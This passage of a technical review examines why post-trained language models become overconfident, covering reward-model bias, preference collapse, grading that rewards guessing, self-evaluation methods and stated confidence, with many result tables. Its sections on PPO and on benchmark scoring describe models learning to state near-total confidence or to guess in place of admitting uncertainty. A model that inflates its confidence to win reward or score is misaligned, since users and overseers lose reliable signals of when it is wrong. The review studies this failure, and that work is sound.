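Leng and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in two PPO runs with the same reward model. One run used ordinary prompts, and the other asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts so that the reward could act on the scores directly. The table gives the ECE of the stated confidence when the models answered without reasoning first. It also gives the sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals the average stated confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

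| Test | ECE, before PPO | ECE, ordinary PPO | ECE, PPO with scores | Sum, before PPO | Sum, ordinary PPO | Sum, PPO with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
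| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91% | 91% | 100% |

When the reward could influence the model's confidence scores, the model apparently learned to state almost total confidence every time. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance. A large fixed bonus would produce this pattern. With the same prompts, a corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six tests, which strengthens the case that the reward was responsible.

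Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect. In this table ECE fell on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse. Stated confidence seems to have risen slightly on most of the tests, and accuracy rose by more on the four where ECE fell.

The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, where adding confidence scores to the prompts raised the same sum by less than two points on every test. That run used a lower learning rate and started with a penalty coefficient, β, five times as large. Either could explain the difference. A larger β shrinks the factor e^(r/β) by which a bonus r changes the odds. The bias in reward models looks real, but how much overconfidence it causes depends on the training. These experiments concern stated confidence and do not explain why answer-token probabilities become too high.

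### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* offers an explanation for token probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses. Preference collapse means that the trained model favors this response by more than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l the other, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer y_w.

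The formula for the optimum shows one way this can happen. In the usual model of human preferences, a 70% majority corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Training adds that difference divided by β to the log-odds. If the reference model was evenly split and β is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 8.5 and the preferred response ends up with 99.98% of the probability. It would get exactly 70% only if β were 1. Under this model of preferences, collapse can therefore occur even if the reward is learned perfectly. (Leng and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their own DPO training, although short training keeps a model well away from the optimum.)

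The paper then argues that a model trained to strongly favor one of two responses does the same on new pairs, and that on multiple-choice questions it puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. This would explain overconfidence on tasks that the preference data never covered.

The claim that collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions is the least certain part of this explanation. The paper measures overconfidence in models that have already gone through preference training, but its main experiments do not isolate collapse as the cause. Collapse also cannot explain the overconfidence of models that had only instruction tuning, such as Vicuna. Finally, the share of people who prefer a response is different from the probability that it is correct. If 70% of people prefer a response for its tone, a model that gives it 70% of the probability matches their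 preferences but may still be poorly calibrated on facts.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of popular benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. They compare two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure, and Model B is the same except that it always guesses. If both can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing, A scores 60, while B guesses on the other 40 and scores about 70. A developer who selects models by such scores will choose B.

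This explains why a chat model gives a specific answer when it should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain why its probabilities are wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked confident, but a confidence estimate based on agreement between the samples would have been low. The model's probabilities may therefore have been reasonable even though it should have declined to answer.

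Grading can also affect the probabilities if developers use the same scoring as a training reward, as they often do in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. As in the sharpening example, this right-or-wrong reward favors giving the most likely answer every time. Benchmarks that developers use only to compare finished models have an indirect influence. Kalai and colleagues argue for this influence based on incentives but don't measure it in an experiment.

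Their analysis of pretraining adds a complication, because it implies that a calibrated base model must make some false statements. They derive a lower bound on the share of a base model's output that is wrong:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term err_iiv is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort valid statements (the set V) from erroneous ones (the set E). For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model assigns high probability and compares how often they appear in the model's output with how often they appear in the training text.

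When facts follow no pattern, err_iiv stays high, so a model can avoid false statements only if δ is large. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output is very different from its training text. Post-training that reduces hallucinations may therefore have to raise δ. Raising it would not harm users, because δ concerns how closely the model imitates text, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

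### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The cheapest test needs only a base model, its chat model and a set of two-option questions. For each question, researchers could plot the chat model's log-odds for the first option against the base model's and fit a line:

$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{chat}} = A + B\cdot\text{log-odds}_{\text{base}}$$

Pure sharpening predicts A = 0 and the same B, above 1, for every subject. A fixed bonus for one option, such as "true", predicts B = 1 and a nonzero A. Extreme preference collapse predicts a step, with the chat model giving one option almost all the probability even where the base model split it nearly evenly. New knowledge would scatter the points around any of these patterns. The plot requires no answer key, so researchers could include subjects with few labelled questions.

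In the translated MMLU questions, instruction tuning changed Llama 3.1's probabilities less in Yoruba, where the base model was close to an even split, than in English. The effect of tuning therefore seems to grow gradually with the strength of the base model's preference, rather than appear in full at any slight preference, although this result concerns supervised tuning and not preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, however, a fitted temperature removed less than half of Tülu's calibration error. It should have removed nearly all of it if post-training had only sharpened the probabilities.

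Other explanations require new training runs:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning teaches confidence on easy examples | Tune one base model on easy examples and on hard ones, in equal amounts | More overconfidence on unrelated tasks after the easy examples, but good calibration on held-out examples of each kind |
| Instruction tuning overfits | Save checkpoints and track the loss on held-out tuning examples | Calibration worsens when that loss starts to rise |
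| Reward training sharpens probabilities | Repeat PPO with several values of β | A smaller β gives a steeper line, still passing through zero |
| Reward models favor confident wording | Train with and without the bias, keeping the prompts the same | Stated confidence changes much more than answer-token probability |
| Preference collapse spreads | Run DPO on pairs that differ only in style and have known preference shares | Confidence in MMLU letters rises although no training pair contained a factual choice |
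| Grading rewards guessing | Train with and without a penalty for wrong answers | The model without the penalty declines to answer less often |

Leng and colleagues have come closest to running one of these, by replacing the biased reward model while keeping the prompts the same. They measured only stated confidence, so repeating their comparison with answer-token probabilities would show whether the bias affects those too.

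## Does self-evaluation carry over to new tasks, and does it survive post-training?

Self-evaluation carries over to new tasks only in part. Base models tend to score their right answers above their wrong ones on tasks as different as trivia and programming, but the scores are well calibrated only if the prompt contains judged examples from the same task. In the most direct comparison of base and chat models, post-training made the calibration of these scores much worse. Two other studies measured only how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and in those the chat models usually did better than their base models.

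Self-evaluation could be especially useful for chat models, since a model judging its finished answer might give a sensible estimate of whether it is correct, even where reward training has sharpened the probability the model assigns to that answer.

### Judging sampled answers with P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on answers that their base models had written. They sampled each answer at a temperature of 1 and then asked the same model whether the answer was true. They used five tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, GSM8K, Lambada (filling in the missing last word of a passage) and HumanEval (writing Python functions that must pass tests).

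Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging the options in a multiple-choice test, probably because it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. In the experiments, models of every size were better at classifying answers written by smaller models, which supports this explanation.

Without examples from the test, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost every answer got more than 50%, whether it was right or wrong. The largest model still gave noticeably higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. (Even this condition was not free of examples. The prompt contained six handwritten ones, which resembled the trivia, arithmetic and fill-in-the-blank tasks.)

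With 20 examples from the same test, the largest model's P(True) became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they seem to have taught the model how to use the scale, not how to recognize mistakes. Suppose a model gives 55% to answers that are right 90% of the time and 45% to answers that are right 20% of the time. It already separates the two groups, so the examples only need to move the scores further apart.

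The need for these examples weakens the claim that self-evaluation transfers, because anyone with a new task would first have to collect 20 questions, have the model answer them and mark the answers. Plaut and colleagues used the same number of solved questions to set a confidence threshold for chat models, without any self-evaluation. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the handwritten prompt was better than the examples at picking out answers worth keeping, possibly because the answers to these tasks are long.

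Kadavath and colleagues improved self-evaluation further by showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. If the samples for "Who was the third president of the United States?" include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the model can consider that disagreement when it judges "James Monroe". This helped significantly on the three short-answer tasks and less on the other two. The method needs no marked answers, so it suits an unfamiliar task better than the 20 examples do, but it requires five times as many samples.

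Self-evaluation also became more useful as models grew. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. Brier scores can hide this trend, because a small model that fails nearly every programming problem gets a very good score by giving all its answers a P(True) near zero.

A newer study, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), found no such dependence on size. It tested four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three sets of questions, from general to specialized. How well the scores ranked answers did not change systematically with model size or specialization. That is encouraging for unfamiliar subjects, but the result uses the best of several scoring methods for each combination of model and question set. GPT-4.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 had different best methods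 on all three sets, so someone with a new subject would not know in advance which method to choose.

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) supports the view that base models can evaluate their own answers better than the usual question reveals. It tested whether the base versions of Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) could predict how another language model would grade their open-ended answers. They largely could before being trained to do so, and training on 160 examples improved their calibration on held-out questions from three benchmarks. Because the grades came from a language model, the result shows that the models can predict a judge's grades, but not necessarily whether their answers are correct.

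### P(IK) beyond trivia

P(IK) is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. To predict it, Kadavath and colleagues added a new output to each of their base models and trained the whole model. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the model to output about 67%.

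On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The table shows its results on other tasks, and those of a second version trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions collected from GitHub. A question counted as known if the model got it right in more than half of its samples.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
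|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version of P(IK) trained only on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic questions than at ranking trivia questions, but its probabilities for arithmetic were poor. On Lambada, it gave low probabilities to every question, including the many that the model could answer. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. P(IK) was mostly underconfident on new tasks, which is safer than overconfidence but would lead a user to reject many good answers.

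Only GSM8K was new to both versions, so it is the test of transfer. The large improvement on Lambada with broader training doesn't show transfer, because Lambada was one of the four training tasks. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so training on varied tasks helped with an unfamiliar one. Calibration also improved, but the errors changed from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. The GSM8K Brier scores make the self-evaluation look better than it is, because the model failed most of the problems and low predictions of success were usually correct.

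It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows rather than how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 41% on the 826 that only the second got right. The second model's average was 48% on those 826 questions and 41% on the other 650. P(IK) therefore contained only a little information about the individual model.

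P(IK) responded sensibly to new information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised it, although misleading hints partly fooled the model.

These results all come from base models with extra training, so they do not show how RLHF affects P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues expected RLHF models to be less well calibrated and warned that some of their methods might work less well on those models.

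Later studies mostly agree that a trained estimate transfers between similar tasks but not reliably between different ones. Many of them use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and leaves the model itself unchanged:

- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to new question sets in the same domain, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics, for example.
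- *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes on a reasoning model. They transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic to mathematics.
- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained P(IK) on the science questions in ARC with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reports a degree of transfer to other tasks, including GSM8K.

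*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) adds a baseline that the other studies need, the probability the model gave to its whole answer. This baseline requires no training. Outside the training data, only one trained method beat it, and only for one model in one setting. Training on marked answers from an old task may therefore help very little on a new one.

### P(True) before and after post-training

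Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested P(True) on MMLU with the prompts, templates and six pairs of models from their answer-letter comparison. They showed each model a question's four options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they did not include judged examples.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat, plain prompt | ECE, chat, template | Brier, base | Brier, chat, plain prompt | Brier, chat, template |
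|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.565 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.317 |

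ECE rose for all six models. The average went from 0.096 to 0.272 with the plain prompt and to 0.288 inside the template, so post-training again accounted for most of the increase. The template itself raised ECE for three models and lowered it for the other three.

Even before post-training, the small Gemma model was calibrated but no more useful than a constant answer of 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.1875, and the small Llama was slightly worse than the constant. Inside the template, five of the six chat models had a worse Brier score than the constant, and the sixth, the large Llama, was barely better. The small Gemma chat model's ECE of 0.655 suggests that it gave the options about 90% each on average, though only one of the four could be right.

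Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, but for the large Llama the two published scores allow a rough estimate of how informative its judgments were. The three-part formula for the Brier score gives

$$\text{resolution} = \text{calibration term} + 0.1875 - \text{Brier}$$

The calibration term is at least the square of the ECE. Resolution was therefore at least 0.089 for the base model and 0.090 for the chat model with the plain prompt. To keep a resolution of 0.089 inside the template, the chat model would need a calibration term of 0.084. With an ECE of only 0.113, that requires at least one group of answers whose confidence was about 75 points off. This is possible but unlikely. For this model, post-training itself probably left the judgments as informative as before, and the template made them less so. (The formula is only approximate for binned confidences, and the other five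 models' scores do not allow a similar conclusion.)

### Chat models often rank better when asked directly

Two other studies compare base and chat models on this kind of question, and both measure only ranking. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, used four pairs of models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They took about 6,800 true statements from Wikipedia data and made a false version of each, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China", by swapping in another answer of the same type. They asked each model whether each statement was true and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

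Every instruction-tuned model separated true statements from false ones better than its base model. Mahaut and colleagues expected this, because the method requires models to follow the instructions in the prompt. The base models did better when the researchers ignored the question and used the average log-probability of the statement's words. The base models' poor results may therefore reflect difficulty with the format, much as base models can seem underconfident when they are unlikely to reply with an answer letter.

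*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested P(True) on the models' own answers, using Kadavath and colleagues' prompt without examples. The table gives the AUROC for five of the paper's ten datasets. Winobias tests whether a model can work out who a pronoun refers to when the answer goes against a gender stereotype, and IMDB tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive.

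| Dataset | Mistral (7B), base | Mistral (7B), chat | Llama 3 (8B), base | Llama 3 (8B), chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Film roles | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| IMDB | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The Llama chat model did better than its base model on all five tests. The Mistral chat model did better than its base model on the two tests of factual recall and worse on the other three. Most of the AUROC scores are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so neither the base nor the chat models were good at judging their own answers without examples. The base and chat models also made different mistakes, which can change the AUROC even if self-evaluation has not improved.

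Orgad and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct much better with a trained probe than with P(True). On Winobias, the Mistral chat model's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.45, but a probe that read the activations at the words of the answer reached 0.92. The activations therefore held information about correctness that P(True) missed. But these probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they were no better than measures based on the answer's token probabilities. To stay accurate on such tasks, a probe needs marked answers from the new task. P(True) needs no marked answers, but it is often close to guessing.

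Mahaut and colleagues ran a rare test of whether post-training affects this transfer. They trained probes on the Wikipedia statements and applied them to statements made from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.15 to 0.31 lower on PopQA than on the Wikipedia statements. There, the base and chat models scored 0.80 and 0.81 for the large Falcon, 0.66 and 0.59 for the small one, and 0.62 and 0.75 for Mistral 7B on PopQA. Post-training had no consistent effect across these three pairs.

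All of this is compatible with the MMLU results, because a model can rank statements well and still be far too confident in all of them. Both ranking studies also use older models than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do, which is another reason the results might differ.

### More confidence in the assistant's answers

Kadavath and colleagues point out that a base model usually has no way to tell its own words from text that someone else supplied. A chat template marks which messages come from the assistant, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects confidence. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the chat model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence using P(True), a stated percentage, and a stated phrase from "very low" to "very high".

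The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's message. The first four rows are averages over the six open chat models.

| Test | P(True): confidence | P(True): ECE | Percentage: confidence | Percentage: ECE | Phrase: confidence | Phrase: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.268 | +0.261 |
| MMLU without options | +0.075 | +0.063 | +0.165 | +0.148 | +0.196 | +0.181 |
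| GSM8K | +0.195 | +0.142 | +0.101 | +0.080 | +0.135 | +0.139 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.094 | +0.071 | +0.080 | +0.063 | +0.109 | +0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | +0.076 | +0.077 | +0.112 | +0.087 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The effect had the same direction everywhere, including for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its size varied widely. On GSM8K, the ECE for P(True) rose by 0.294 for the small Qwen3 and by only 0.004 for the large Gemma. The models' confidences in the four MMLU options should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, for answers in the assistant's message and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

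Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. They attribute the bias to the model treating an answer in its own message as if there must have been a good reason to give it.

On MMLU, however, the model would not have given most of these answers. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so the experiment shows the effect of where an answer appears, not who wrote it. The two prompts for stated confidence also differ in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), which alone could change the reply. A test with identical wording, using only answers the model had produced, would measure the bias more cleanly.

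### Moving the answer to the user's message

The experiment leads directly to the proposed remedy, in which a program copies the chat model's answer into a new user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. This needs no training, marked answers or access to the weights, so it also works for closed models. The table shows the average results for the six open models on MMLU.

| Measure | ECE, base | ECE, chat, assistant's message | ECE, chat, user's message | Brier, base | Brier, chat, assistant's message | Brier, chat, user's message |
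|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.342 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.288 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

For P(True), the remedy removed about half of the difference in ECE between the chat models and their base models. For percentages, it removed most of the difference, but only because the base models were badly calibrated too. For phrases, the chat models ended up better calibrated than the base models.

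The improvement is less impressive when compared with always answering 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. After the remedy, only the phrases beat that score on average, and only because the two Qwen3 models scored 0.060 and 0.064. Without those two models, the average for phrases is 0.241. Their scores are surprisingly good and need replicating, since the next-best score in the experiment is 0.099, for the base version of the large Llama.

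Lowering confidence also does not always improve calibration. For the small Qwen3, moving the answer to the user's message reduced the average P(True) by 16 points, but ECE stayed at about 0.21. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear difference in how the move affected confidence in right and wrong answers. The exception was a group of wrong answers that got almost no confidence in the user's message but up to 60% in the assistant's. Moving the answer would help a user find those mistakes, but in other cases it may do little more than lower the scores.

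As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues acknowledge, the remedy doesn't change the model's weights or the causes of its overconfidence, and they tested it only on questions with objective answers. MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA are also old, public benchmarks, so the post-training data may have contained similar questions. The ownership bias appears on mathematics as well as facts, which makes it more likely to appear on unfamiliar tasks too. But testing whether the remedy would bring confidence close to accuracy on such tasks would require tasks known to be absent from the post-training data.

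## Are confidences stated in words better calibrated across domains?

On factual questions, the confidence that a chat model states is often better calibrated than the agreement among its repeated answers. Stated confidence is less reliable on reasoning problems and specialist subjects, where models often state high confidence whether or not they are right. In the most direct comparison, base models' stated confidences were better calibrated than those of their chat versions, but both were poorly calibrated.

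### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, tested whether a model that learns to state its confidence on one task can do so on another. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on addition and subtraction. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer (right or wrong) and a target confidence. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 59% of one type right, every answer of that type had a target of 59%.

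They then tested the model on two other kinds of arithmetic. The "Multiply-divide" questions used new operations and were somewhat harder. The "Multi-answer" questions had several right answers (for example, "Name any prime number below 208") and were much easier for GPT-3. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins with equal numbers of questions.

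| Confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word, trained | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of "true", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Token probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
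| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence did best on the Multi-answer questions, although it was too low, because GPT-3 got most of the training questions wrong and so learned to state low confidences. Token probability is at a disadvantage on this test because a model that can name many primes below 208 spreads its probability over all of them, so each correct answer gets only a small share.

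On Multiply-divide, the untrained token probability beat both kinds of stated confidence. The scores in the last row imply that GPT-3 answered about 18% of these questions correctly. Always stating 18% would have given a Brier score of about 0.146, better than the 0.155 for the trained numbers, although Lin and colleagues describe the model as "moderately calibrated" after the shift.

When the researchers trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide instead, the calibration error of its stated numbers on Multi-answer rose to 0.407, slightly worse than the constant's 0.395. GPT-3 rarely gets multiplication and division right, so confidences above 50% hardly appeared in the training data. The researchers suspect that the model could only state numbers it had seen during training. A model trained this way may stay underconfident on a much easier new task, or be overconfident on a much harder one.

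### Stated confidence against repeated samples

Tian and colleagues asked chat models for their confidence, without training them to state it. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exam questions), and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Their main result compares the stated confidence with sampling-based confidence, which they describe as the models' conditional probabilities but estimate from ten samples per question.

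Each cell below gives three ECEs. The first is for the samples, the second is for one guess with a stated probability, and the third is for four guesses, each with a stated probability. For the third, the model's answer is the guess with the highest probability.

| Chat model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
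| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

(The paper's definition of ECE squares the gap, but these figures look like ordinary gaps. If they were squared, some of the Brier scores in the same tables would imply that the models separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which is implausible.)

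Confidence stated with one guess beat confidence estimated from samples in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but the difference was usually small on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses made a much larger difference on those two tests, probably because the model has to consider alternatives before it gives a number. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

Calibration still depended heavily on the domain. GPT-4 used markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two tests, which suggests that it partly detected that the questions were harder. But the drop in confidence was too small, and its ECE with four guesses was 0.198 on TruthfulQA, against 0.041 on TriviaQA.

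Better calibration did not always make mistakes easier to find. With one guess on TriviaQA, the score Tian and colleagues call "AUC" was lower for stated confidence than for confidence estimated from samples in Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915) and Llama 2 (0.793 against 0.865). Part of the difference may come from the answers, since the most common of ten replies is often more accurate than a single reply.

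The paper's results show that asking a chat model for its confidence can give better calibration than estimating confidence from its samples. They do not show that post-training leaves stated confidence unharmed, because the paper compares the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only on log probabilities.

### Reasoning problems and professional subjects

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results for five models on eight tasks, ranging from arithmetic to professional law. The basic prompt asked for one answer and a confidence. The stated confidences were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Averaged over the tasks, ECE ranged from 0.180 for GPT-4 to 0.520 for GPT-3. The table shows the two strongest models.

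| Task | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-4 ECE | GPT-4 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.310 | 0.810 |
| SVAMP (simpler math word problems) | 0.224 | 0.632 | 0.107 | 0.567 |
| Dates | 0.470 | 0.570 | 0.180 | 0.680 |
| Counting objects | 0.471 | 0.541 | 0.268 | 0.520 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 0.260 | 0.528 | 0.161 | 0.553 |
| Sports | 0.251 | 0.432 | 0.154 | 0.600 |
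| Professional law | 0.443 | 0.505 | 0.173 | 0.609 |
| Business ethics | 0.234 | 0.552 | 0.085 | 0.680 |

GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers to law questions, with an AUROC of 0.505. GPT-4 did better on most tasks, but its average AUROC was only 0.627.

A low ECE can hide this weakness. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was 0.064, lower than for any task in the table, yet its confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong. Other prompts that reduced ECE had much the same limitation, because they mainly raised accuracy while stated confidences stayed high.

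The study also compared stated confidence with the agreement among five sampled answers from GPT-3.5. The stated confidence came from a prompt that asked for several guesses, as in Tian and colleagues' work, and the samples came from a step-by-step prompt.

| Task | ECE, several guesses | ECE, five samples | AUROC, several guesses | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
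| Dates | 0.261 | 0.170 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.140 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.124 | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.790 |

Confidence estimated from agreement between samples was better calibrated on the two tasks that involve calculation, while stated confidence was better calibrated on the other three. This largely reconciles the two papers, since Tian and colleagues tested only factual questions. One plausible reason is that calculation mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, while a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every sample. Neither method was good at finding mistakes in law.

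### Base and chat models on MMLU

Unlike Xiong and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their own chat versions, using the same six pairs and three conditions as in their P(True) test on MMLU. The models again judged each question's four options one at a time, but this time responded with a percentage or one of seven phrases.

| Model | Percentage: base | Percentage: chat, plain prompt | Percentage: chat, template | Phrase: base | Phrase: chat, plain prompt | Phrase: chat, template |
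|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.348 | 0.649 | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.412 | 0.502 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.359 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.345 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.677 | 0.336 | 0.526 | 0.456 |

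The base model had the lower ECE in every comparison. With the plain prompt, post-training raised ECE by an average of 16 points for percentages and 11 for phrases, and the template added about five or six more. The large Llama was an exception. Post-training raised its ECE for percentages by only four points, and the template added another 20.

None of these models was good at the task. Only the large Llama had a better Brier score than a constant confidence of 25% would get, when it gave percentages with the plain prompt (0.141 for the base model and 0.174 for the chat model).

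The confidences may also differ from the numbers a chat model would write to a user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the probability of every allowed response, corrected it for the model's general preference for some responses over others, and took the highest, rather than letting the model write freely. This allowed them to include base models even when those models would not have written a percentage on their own.

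### One answer or all four options

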